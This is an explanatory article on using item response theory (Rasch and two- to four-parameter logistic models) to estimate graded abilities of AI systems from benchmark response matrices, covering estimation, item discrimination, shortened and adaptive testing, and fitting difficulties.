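# Item response models and the attribution of graded abilities to AI systems

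## From test scores to abilities

Item response theory is a family of statistical models, developed in educational testing, that treat an ability as a quantity a test-taker can have more or less of. The chance of a right answer rises with the test-taker's ability and falls with the question's difficulty, usually along an S-shaped logistic curve. Examining bodies have long used such models to run tests like the GRE, an American admission test for graduate schools, in which a computer chooses later questions to suit the candidate's earlier answers. Over the past decade, researchers have begun to apply the same models to AI systems. Instead of loosely claiming that a system "can" program or do arithmetic, they hope to use ordinary test scores to estimate how much of each ability it has.

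### The response matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is an item (AI papers also call it an instance). An item may be a multiple-choice question about law, a bug to fix in real software, or a task to complete on a website.

When testers run several systems on the same benchmark, the results form a response matrix, a table with one row per system and one column per item. In its simplest form, each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. *Data*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, lists dozens of these matrices. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The one for SWE-bench Verified, in which systems fix reported faults in software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns.

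Researchers have to choose what each row of the matrix stands for. In the SWE-bench matrix, a row is a language model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. A better scaffold can raise the success rate of an unchanged language model, so an ability estimated from that row belongs to the pair. Some cells may also be empty. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems, has results in only 88.8% of its cells, because testers ran the older language models on earlier, smaller versions of the collection. These gaps are not random, because newer systems tend to be stronger.

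Accuracy is the average of a row, the share of items that the system got right. If Y<sub>ij</sub> is the result of system i on item j, and there are M items, then

accuracy of system i = (Y<sub>i1</sub> + Y<sub>i2</sub> + … + Y<sub>iM</sub>) / M

Most published benchmark results are numbers of this kind. They make no use of the columns, which hold a good deal of information. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports results for twelve language models on medical questions. All twelve answered 47% of the questions correctly, and all twelve missed another 3.5%. Those questions affect every score equally, so only the remaining half can distinguish one system from another. The columns also show that a 0 is not always a plain failure of the system. On 94 of the 107 questions that every model missed, at least eight of the twelve gave the same "wrong" answer, and for some of these the question or the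 official answer is probably at fault.

### Classical test theory

Why should an average of right answers tell anyone about an ability? The oldest answer is classical test theory, which psychologists began to develop at the start of the twentieth century. It splits every observed score into two parts:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The true score is the test-taker's average over endless independent repetitions of the test. The error is zero on average and uncorrelated with the true score. On these assumptions, chance errors cancel out as a test gets longer, and the average score approaches T. A system with a true score of 70% that takes 100 items, each a fresh random draw, will usually score within about five percentage points of 70%. With 10,000 items, it will usually score within half a point.

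Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators rely on this theory in nearly all AI evaluations without admitting it. Evaluators average the scores, treat every item as equally informative and call the result the system's capability. Jo and Wilson object that a score is evidence of ability only under some theory of what ability is, and that evaluators have mostly adopted this one by default. Their objection is not to averaging as such.

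Classical test theory is a weak basis for inferring abilities from test scores. A true score belongs to a particular test, so every system has a higher true score on an easier test. An item's difficulty is the share of test-takers who get it right, so the same item looks easier when the test-takers are stronger. The true score and the item difficulties therefore have to be interpreted together.

The assumption about errors is also doubtful for AI. A student who misreads a question on Monday may read it properly on Tuesday, and it is fairly reasonable to treat such lapses as noise. Jo and Wilson point out that the errors of AI systems vary systematically with the wording of the item, the settings of the language model and the text before the question. For example, *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on adding pairs of long numbers and found that GPT-5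 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. This is probably because GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, which leaves a shorter group at other lengths. Repeating the test does not average this effect out. A million problems with 50-digit numbers would measure accuracy at 50 digits very precisely but leave accuracy at 51 digits unknown.

### Two systems at 70%

Suppose two systems take a benchmark of ten addition problems, one for each length from one to ten digits.

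| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| System B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

By accuracy the two are equal. System A has the row one would expect from a limited ability to add, with success up to some length and failure beyond it. System B is stranger. It adds ten-digit numbers and gets two-digit sums wrong, which might mean that it trips over some detail of how the short problems are laid out, or that it is doing something other than adding. (With one problem per length it might also just be bad luck, so a real test would need many problems in each column.)

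A and B tie only because of the mix of items. On the five shortest problems alone, A scores 100% and B scores 40%, while on the five longest A scores 40% and B scores 100%. Which system ranks higher therefore depends on the problem lengths the test designer chose. Different items can also produce the same score. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sketches two benchmarks made of different kinds of items on which one system scores the same.

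Real results have the same feature in a milder form. In NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a group of language models averages about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. One set has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, and more of the variation lay between questions. On the logic questions, the models more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. This difference is not visible in the 83% average, but it would matter to a user who can make several attempts.

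Language models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in reliability. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 164 pairs of language models whose accuracies were within three points of each other. It measures reliability as the share of questions that a model answers correctly across most rewordings. In 143 of the pairs, the models differed more in this share than in accuracy.

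*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) contrasts accuracy, which counts every item the same, with item response models, which take the characteristics of the items into account. The simplest item response model would still give A and B the same ability, because it too uses only the total score, and B's odd row would show up as a poor fit. Models that also let items differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones can give A and B different abilities. When Jo and Wilson fitted such a model to seven small language models, one from the Qwen family had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on one of them, because its questions were harder.

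### Performance and ability

Suppose system A gets seven of ten addition problems right, and we infer that it can add numbers of up to seven digits. The score describes only A's performance on those ten problems, but we have now attributed an ability to A, which should also show on other problems in that range. If A then fails a fresh batch of five-digit problems, we were wrong about the ability, although it is still true that A scored 70% on the first ten.

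*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to illustrate the difference between a reading and a measurement. People accept the height of the mercury as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. For most benchmarks, nobody has a comparable account of how an ability produces the score.

Generalized accuracy falls between a test score and an ability. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full version of the NIST work, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy concerns the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because the benchmark's makers could have picked other questions, so two systems may differ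 clearly on the fixed set but not on the universe. Generalized accuracy only has to stay the same when the questions are replaced with similar ones, whereas an ability also has to stay the same when they are replaced with easier or harder ones, which is a much stronger requirement. For this reason, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts success across tasks, and separates it from the demands of each task.

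Even modest changes to a test's items can upset a ranking. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models when researchers removed faulty items from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Roughly 8.8% of the items had ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. Removing them could raise the model's original score of 80.9% to 88.7% at most, but the score given for the cleaned benchmark is 94.6%, so if the figures are right, regrading or some other change must also have contributed. Still, a ranking that depends this heavily on faulty items is a poor guide to which model is better at mathematics.

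Some benchmark makers respond by making weaker claims. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) presents its scores as evidence of observed performance rather than underlying competence, a distinction with a long history in philosophy and linguistics. That position is safe, but readers usually want to know how the system will do on new questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) instead accepts that researchers will keep inferring abilities from scores, and argues that they should borrow standards for these inferences from validity theory, the part of psychology concerned with whether a test measures what its makers intend.

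### From "it can add" to "it adds up to six digits"

We usually say that a child can or cannot swim, or that a program can or cannot add. This all-or-nothing description works for a pocket calculator but quickly fails for a language model. Bie and colleagues gave each of their systems 100 addition problems at every length from one digit to 100 and asked for only the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, added short numbers well and long ones badly, and most of the systems tested already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Saying that such a system can add overstates its ability, while saying that it cannot add understates it.

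A graded attribution specifies a range and a success rate, such as "it adds numbers of up to six digits correctly at least 99% of the time". It should also specify the conditions, such as whether the system can run code. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually computed the sum with a short program, and most of the drop in accuracy disappeared. The remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

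Whether "up to six digits" is a natural description depends on how the success rate falls as problems get longer. If a system has a 1% chance of error at each digit, independently of the others, it will get about 90% of ten-digit problems right, 50% at 69 digits and 37% at 100. This decline is gradual, so any limit drawn on it is arbitrary. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had language models without tools repeat one simple operation many times, for instance replacing each letter of a string with the next in the alphabet, or adding long numbers. Accuracy stayed almost perfect on short inputs and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 depending on the language model and the task. Independent errors could not account for any of their 19 accuracy curves. When accuracy falls this sharply,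 "reliable up to length N" describes something real about the system.

In Bie and colleagues' data, however, one common mistake, a wrong carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10, looked largely independent from column to column. Accuracy also did not always fall with length. GPT-5 did better at lengths that were multiples of three, so it could fail at one length and do better at the next. A single upper limit is therefore a simplification even for addition, where an item's difficulty seems obvious from the item itself.

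Such limits also go out of date. *LLM Mental Math*, one person's informal check, updated in June 2026, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, on products from 12 × 12 to a pair of nine-digit numbers. Each system tried each product only five times, and a system that succeeds 55% of the time would still get five out of five about once in twenty. But the newer systems are clearly better at this than those of a year earlier.

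If ability comes in degrees, saying that a system "can" do something leaves several questions open. Suppose a system adds eight-digit numbers correctly 60% of the time. That figure is consistent with the system having the ability and sometimes slipping, lacking it and sometimes getting lucky, or having it in part. Someone also has to decide whether succeeding half the time is enough to say that the system can add, or whether it must succeed 95% or 99.9% of the time. An average of 95% may come from a few scattered errors or from total failure on one describable kind of problem, such as sums with a long run of carries. This is one reason some researchers want testers to publish results item by item. If a system solves thousands of longer sums but gets one short sum wrong every time, the failure may be a quirk of that item, or it may show that the system was not adding even when its answers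 were correct.

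## Item response theory step by step

The simplest item response model uses one number for each system, its ability, and one number for each item, its difficulty. Later versions usually keep one number for the system and add more for the item.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model in 1960. It places the ability θ of a system and the difficulty b of an item on the same scale:

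P = σ(θ − b)

Here P is the chance of success, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. With one more unit of ability it succeeds 73% of the time, with two 88% and with three 95%. Plotting P against θ gives the item's characteristic curve. Under the Rasch model all items' curves have the same S shape, and a harder item's curve sits further to the right.

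The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Data*, gives the usual remedy, which is to set the average ability or the average difficulty to zero. If the average ability is zero, a system with θ = 0 has average ability among the systems tested, rather than no ability.

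### Discrimination

Real items differ in how cleanly they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The American psychometrician Frederic Lord laid the groundwork for it in 1952, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed the logistic version in 1968.

For example, a system with θ = 0.5 might answer three items with a = 1.5 and difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 2. For the easy item, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the chance of a correct answer is σ(2.25), or about 0.90. For the middle item, θ − b is zero, so the chance is 0.50. For the hard item, it is σ(−2.25), or about 0.10. With a = 1, as in the Rasch model, the chances would be 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18, and with a = 3 they would be 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

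As a grows, the curve approaches a step at b, where the probability of success jumps from 0 to 1. When people say without qualification that a system "can" do something, they are in effect describing this extreme case.

### The guessing floor and the slip ceiling

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a system that knows nothing will still be right about a quarter of the time. Birnbaum's three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing parameter, c, which sets a floor under the curve:

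P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to read the formula, in which the test-taker knows the answer with probability σ(a(θ − b)) and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability c. The paper is about job tests that let people use an AI assistant. A candidate who cannot do the human part of the task can still submit the assistant's answer, so the floor c is the assistant's success rate, which may be far above chance.

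Strong systems also fail easy items. They may drop a digit, or put a correct answer in a format that the grading program cannot read. The two-parameter model leaves almost no room for such lapses. A system with θ = 4 would fail an item with b = −1 and a = 1.5 only about once in 1,800 attempts, so a single lapse can pull its estimated ability down sharply. The four-parameter model lowers the top of the curve from 1 to a ceiling, d:

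P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The slip parameter is 1 − d, the chance of failure despite ample ability. With d = 0.98 and no guessing floor, the same system would fail the easy item about once in 50 attempts, so one failure would be much weaker evidence of low ability. Barton and Lord proposed the ceiling in a 1981 Educational Testing Service report that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites.

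For the system with θ = 0.5, the four models give these chances of success:

| Statistical model | b = −1 | b = 0.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Two-parameter, a = 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Three-parameter, a = 1.5, c = 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Four-parameter, a = 1.5, c = 0.25, d = 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Once there is a floor or a ceiling, b marks the ability at which the success rate is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, rather than one half.

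### What the models assume

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) explains the assumptions behind these models to researchers in language processing. Its test-takers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

The models assume that more ability never lowers the chance of success on an item. AI systems could violate this assumption if, for example, stronger ones refuse a question that weaker ones answer, or notice a complication that the official answer doesn't account for. People can violate it too. One item used by Lalor and colleagues described a man on stilts in a colourful costume, and the official answer was that he was performing. People's success on this item did not rise steadily with their ability, perhaps because careful readers noticed that the description included no performance.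 Lalor and colleagues removed the item.

Local independence is the assumption that, for a system of a given ability, success on one item doesn't change the probability of success on another. Results can still be correlated across systems of different abilities. Suppose half the systems solve each of two items 90% of the time, the other half solve each 10% of the time, and the two results are independent within each half. Each item then has an overall success rate of 50%, but 41% of systems solve both, rather than the 25% we would expect if the results were independent across all systems.

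The assumption fails when items share something besides the ability they measure, such as a reading passage or a software project. A system that misreads the passage may get every question about it wrong. Peh and colleagues recommend treating such a group as a single unit, which psychometricians call a testlet. Otherwise ten related questions count as ten separate pieces of evidence, and the ability estimate looks more precise than it is.

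Fitting the model also requires specifying how many traits the test draws on. The formulas above have one, but other versions have several. Using a single θ for programming assumes that systems better at fixing bugs are also better at writing new code. Lalor and colleagues found that their three kinds of sentence pair drew on three separate abilities, so they fitted a separate model to each. They discarded one group of harder pairs because neither a one-ability nor a two-ability model explained the results well enough to be usable.

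They also assume that different test-takers respond independently. This is doubtful for AI systems, because many of them share a base language model or much of their training data.

### Which failures count

Suppose we already know the difficulty of every item and want to estimate one system's ability from its row of results. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the observed row most probable. Local independence lets us multiply the probabilities of the separate results. If Y<sub>j</sub> is 1 for success on item j and 0 for failure, then under the Rasch model the logarithm of the product is

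log L(θ) = θ ΣY<sub>j</sub> − ΣY<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub> − Σ log(1 + e<sup>θ − b<sub>j</sub></sup>)

In the first term, θ multiplies the total score, ΣY<sub>j</sub>. The second term depends on which items the system solved but not on θ, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. The third term is the same for every row. Two systems with the same total score on the same items therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items they failed. Statisticians call the total score a sufficient statistic for ability.

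The peak is where the slope is zero, which gives

ΣY<sub>j</sub> = ΣP<sub>j</sub>(θ)

In words, the estimate is the ability at which the expected score equals the actual score. A computer can find it by starting from any guess, raising θ if the system did better than predicted and lowering it if the system did worse. In the two-parameter model the same steps lead to

Σa<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>j</sub> = Σa<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>(θ)

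Each success now counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, the total score is no longer sufficient.

An example test has five items with difficulties from −2 to 2. In the two-parameter model, their discriminations are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 2, from the easiest item to the hardest. Three systems each solve three items.

| System | b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Total score | Rasch ability | Weighted score | Two-parameter ability |
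|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.59 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.59 | 4.5 | 1.96 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.59 | 3.0 | 0.77 |

Under the Rasch model all three systems have an ability of 0.59. A system with that ability would produce C's row about 24% of the time, but D's only about once in 1,700 tries. The improbability of D's row does not affect the estimate, so evaluators need separate person-fit statistics to detect it.

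Under the two-parameter model, D comes out far ahead, because the hardest item also has the highest discrimination. If we reverse the order of the discriminations, so that the easiest item has the highest, C gets 0.65 and D gets −0.77. C and E tie because they failed items of equal discrimination, although one of E's failures was on a much easier item than C's.

When systems take the same items under the two-parameter model, only discrimination sets the items' weights, so failing an easy item lowers the ability estimate no more than failing an equally discriminating hard one. Anyone who finds the easy failure more alarming needs a further reason. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* states that a right answer to an easy item affects the ability estimate differently from a right answer to a hard one, which is true when systems take different items.

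A guessing floor is one such reason, since success on a hard item may be luck. If we give all five items a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 0.25, C's ability falls to 0.30. D's estimate falls without limit, because pure guessing fits D's answers better than any level of ability. The same three right answers and two wrong ones can therefore suggest a strong system, a middling one or one that is only guessing, depending on which statistical model the evaluator chooses.

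Perfect scores also cause trouble, because the expected score reaches five out of five only at infinite ability, so the estimate grows without bound. The usual solution is to assume in advance that abilities follow a bell curve centred on zero, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, a perfect score on the Rasch version of this test gives an ability of about 1.4, though that figure depends a good deal on the assumption.

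### The first uses on AI

Lalor and colleagues believed they were the first to apply item response theory to language processing. They began with 180 sentence pairs and collected answers from almost 1,000 people for each pair. After dropping pairs that fitted the model badly or separated people poorly, they had 124 left. They set the ability scale from these people's answers, so 0 meant the ability of an average person in that group.

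They then tested a neural network from 2015. On the easier pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, its accuracy was 96.5% and its ability was −0.13, slightly below the human average. On the harder contradiction pairs, its accuracy fell to 78.9%, but its ability was 1.78, higher than about 96% of the people. (The accuracies come from a larger set of pairs than the abilities do.) A lower score can therefore indicate higher ability if the test is harder. The network's ability was similar on the easier and harder contradiction pairs, at 1.54 and 1.78, although its accuracy differed by nine points.

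In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016) used 128 classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, as the test-takers and each example in a dataset as an item. They also added some artificial classifiers, including three that guessed at random and one that always gave the recorded answer. They fitted the three-parameter model, and on a toy dataset with three categories, the guessing parameter had little to do with guessing. Random guessing succeeded 36% of the time, but the estimated guessing parameters of four sample items ranged from almost 0 to 0.71.

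Discrimination was negative on 20 of the 200 items, meaning that the chance of success fell as ability rose. These were exactly the items to which the researchers had deliberately added noise. Strong classifiers gave the sensible answer, which counted as wrong because it did not match the recorded label, while weak classifiers sometimes matched the label by accident.

Negative discrimination also led many classifiers to be ranked above the perfect classifier, which always gave the recorded answer. Success on an item with a = −1.5 subtracts 1.5 from the weighted score, so matching a wrong label counts as evidence of weakness. When the researchers removed the items with negative discrimination, the perfect classifier moved to the top. The same four researchers published a longer treatment in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019, and Prudêncio's introductory page, *What is Item Response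 Theory?*, lists it among the early applications. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied the approach to video games, treating each game as an item and each game-playing technique as a test-taker.

Later work mostly supports the use of negative discrimination to find faulty items. In *β³-IRT* (2019), a related model produced negative values mostly for wrongly labelled items, and none in data without label noise. The method needs fairly clean training data, because classifiers that learn from wrong labels no longer provide a sound measure of ability. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, where the question with the most negative discrimination, about why demand for rentals had decreased, contained an annotation error.

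But a negative value does not prove that an item is faulty. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) suggests that a dataset with over 70% of its examples in one category may also produce negative values. In a heart-disease dataset with no added noise, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found negative values mainly for patients whose readings resembled those of the other group. Some of those labels were probably correct. Deleting such items makes the ability estimates tidier but may also remove real cases that the best systems get wrong.

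### Item information

An item is most useful when we cannot predict the result. For the two-parameter model, a quantity called Fisher information makes this precise:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is highest when its difficulty equals the system's ability. This maximum is a²/4, so doubling the discrimination a quadruples it. For the system with θ = 0.5 and items with a = 1.5, the middle item's information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. The easy and hard items have only 0.19 each, because the system will probably pass the easy item and fail the hard one.

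The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty items like the middle one give a standard error of about 0.30. Reaching the same standard error would take 58 items like the easy or hard one.

Guessing makes items less informative. Peh and colleagues show that a guessing floor of c multiplies an item's information by 1 − c/P. With c = 0.25, the middle item loses 40% of its information and the hard one loses 78%. Hard multiple-choice questions therefore measure weak systems poorly, because most of those systems' right answers are guesses.

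### Shorter tests

Running a language model on a large benchmark can be expensive. Running one model on HELM, a broad collection of tests, took over 4,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, or cost over $10,000 through a commercial service. If many items are redundant or uninformative, evaluators can leave them out.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) fitted a two-parameter model with several abilities to the results of 395 language models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They then grouped items with similar parameters and kept one representative of each group. A new language model is tested only on these representatives. The fitted model predicts the language model's chance of success on each remaining item, and the estimated accuracy combines these predictions with the actual results. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions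 in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the estimates were within about two percentage points of the full score on average. For the whole leaderboard, 180 items could replace about 29,000.

For MMLU this is a 140-fold reduction, though random sampling alone would achieve much of it. If a language model's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by a little under four percentage points on average, and somewhat over 300 questions would reduce the error to two. Item response theory therefore needs perhaps a third as many questions as random sampling for the same accuracy.

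In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used results from over 5,000 language models on the same six benchmarks to reduce 28,632 items to 858, less than 3% of the total. They first drew many random subsets and kept the ones that best predicted the full scores, then filtered the remaining items by information to cover the whole range of abilities. The short version reproduced each benchmark score with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points and the overall average with an error of 0.58. On MMLU its average error was just under one point, about half that of tinyBenchmarks. Random subsets also did fairly well, with median errors below three points even with 200 items or fewer per benchmark. Kipnis and colleagues also made a second version with entirely different items, for people who test a language model repeatedly and might otherwise tune it to the first.

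An adaptive test selects different items for each system. It starts with a provisional ability estimate, gives the system the unused item that is most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this procedure on safety benchmarks. The main study for general benchmarks is *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter item response models to the results of 102 language models, then tracked six others during training.

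One check was to predict a language model's rank on one benchmark from its results on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten random items scored by accuracy, the prediction was off by 20 places on average. Scoring ten random items by estimated ability reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the ten adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three methods had nearly equal errors of 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places. Adaptive choice helped more with reducing the variation in scores from one training checkpoint to the next. At 500 items, it roughly halved this variation, while ability scoring alone did not reduce it.

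The procedure also avoided mislabelled questions. It seldom selects items with low discrimination, because information depends on a², and many of those items have wrong labels. An adaptive test of 100 MMLU items contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random test of the same length. The test can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one language model, this took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

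However, an adaptive test skips the items that a system should find easy. If the test began at six digits, System B, which added ten-digit numbers but failed on two-digit ones, would pass every item up to ten digits and would never be given the short sums. Shortened tests have a similar weakness, and Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for language models that fail simple questions while answering complicated ones. Both methods estimate a system's general level from a small number of items by assuming that its failures follow the usual order of difficulty, so they are poorly suited to checking that assumption.

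Ability estimates also depend on which systems' results were used to fit the item parameters. Items that none of the 102 language models solved all received the same maximum difficulty. A stronger system would soon reach these items, and the test could not rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly with results from newer language models.

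## Fitting the model to AI systems

Most of the calculations so far took the items' difficulties and discriminations as known. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them from the same response matrix as the abilities. This is harder for AI systems than for human tests, which usually have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions. With MMLU-Pro's 48 systems and 12,257 items, a two-parameter model has 24,514 item parameters, and evaluators have to estimate each item's pair from 48 right or wrong answers.

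### Precise abilities, vague items

Systems are easier to measure than items in such a matrix. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that uncertainty about an ability shrinks with the square root of the number of items, while uncertainty about an item shrinks with the square root of the number of systems. Asking the same language model the same question again does little to improve the item estimates, because it reduces noise in one row without adding another.

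A long benchmark can measure a few systems well. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both the Rasch model and the two-parameter model to SWE-bench Verified, and the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995. The choice between the models hardly matters for ranking those systems. But shortened tests, adaptive tests and searches for mislabelled questions all depend on the item parameters.

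Discrimination is especially hard to estimate from few systems. Suppose ten systems with abilities evenly spaced from −2.25 to 2.25 attempt an item with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1.5. About 35% of the time, every system above some ability level will succeed and every system below it will fail. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, so the estimate of a grows without bound. With 100 systems spread over the same range, this almost never happens.

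Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how much this matters in real data. They ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that look harmful, and tells the truth. Success on an item means giving the response that the benchmark rewards. Three broad factors accounted for most of the variation in the resulting abilities. They split the language models at random into two halves and fitted a two-parameter model to each half separately. Then they took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination the items kept in the second.

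The top items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, another such set. The items that looked best were largely those with lucky results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then added regularization, which assumes in advance that extreme values are unlikely, so that a few neat results cannot move an estimate very far. With regularization, the top items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

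Some of this improvement is automatic. An assumption strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would score 100% on this check but be useless for choosing items. The assumption used here was weaker and left most of the parameters roughly unchanged. The two halves are also not entirely independent samples, because a random split puts closely related systems in both.

A more direct check of the fitted item parameters is to use them to choose items for language models left out of the fitting. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight.

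Guessing floors and slip ceilings are harder still to estimate. Adding the guessing floor improved the fit on only one of the eight benchmarks, by a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, and adding the ceiling improved it on none. On several benchmarks the four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter one. The three-parameter model is just the four-parameter model with the ceiling set to 1, so the best four-parameter fit can't be worse, and the software had failed to find it. The software was estimating up to about 5,000 parameters from about 170 rows of results. Evaluators who want to allow for slips will often have to assume a slip rate, because it can't be estimated from data of this size.

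### Clusters and families

Standard fitting methods usually assume that abilities follow a bell curve, but AI systems often bunch together, particularly at the top, where developers compete on the same benchmarks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 items and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguished between them. In a two-parameter fit, the benchmark gave 2.3 times as much information about a median system as about one in the top ten.

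The items on which the top ten agreed also had higher discrimination than the items on which they differed, 2.52 against 1.82 on average. This sounds backwards, but those items separate the systems of 2023 from the systems of 2025 very well. They do nothing to separate one strong 2025 system from another. An item's discrimination therefore depends on the collection of systems that evaluators used to estimate it. (Some researchers avoid this dependence by rating items directly, without any population of systems.)

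Language models can also be closely related, and related models tend to succeed and fail on the same items for reasons unrelated to general ability. Of the 192 language models in the safety study, 36 come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two appear to be the same model listed under different names. Takayama and Shimizu saw the effect of such relationships in results on high school politics questions. Language models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from those of the French company Mistral.

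A sample of related AI systems contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose 100 systems consist of ten families of ten, and within each family the results on an item have a correlation of 0.5 that ability doesn't explain. For estimating that item's average success rate, the 100 systems provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Fitting the model as if all 100 were independent gives error bars less than half as wide as they should be.

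### Choosing a fitting method

Evaluators can fit the model in several ways. Marginal maximum likelihood, long the usual method in educational testing, averages over all the abilities a system might have and chooses the item parameters that make the results most probable. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, whose spread shows how uncertain the estimates are, but it can be very slow. Variational inference is faster because it optimizes a simpler approximation instead of drawing samples.

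*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a neural method called PSN-IRT. One network estimates the abilities of systems, another estimates the parameters of items, and an item response formula combines the two into the probability that a system answers an item correctly. The paper applied the method to 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. PSN-IRT can handle so few systems and so many items, but 12 systems can produce at most 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 different patterns of right and wrong answers to an item, so most items must have the same pattern as at least one other item. The results give no reason to assign different parameters to items with the same pattern.

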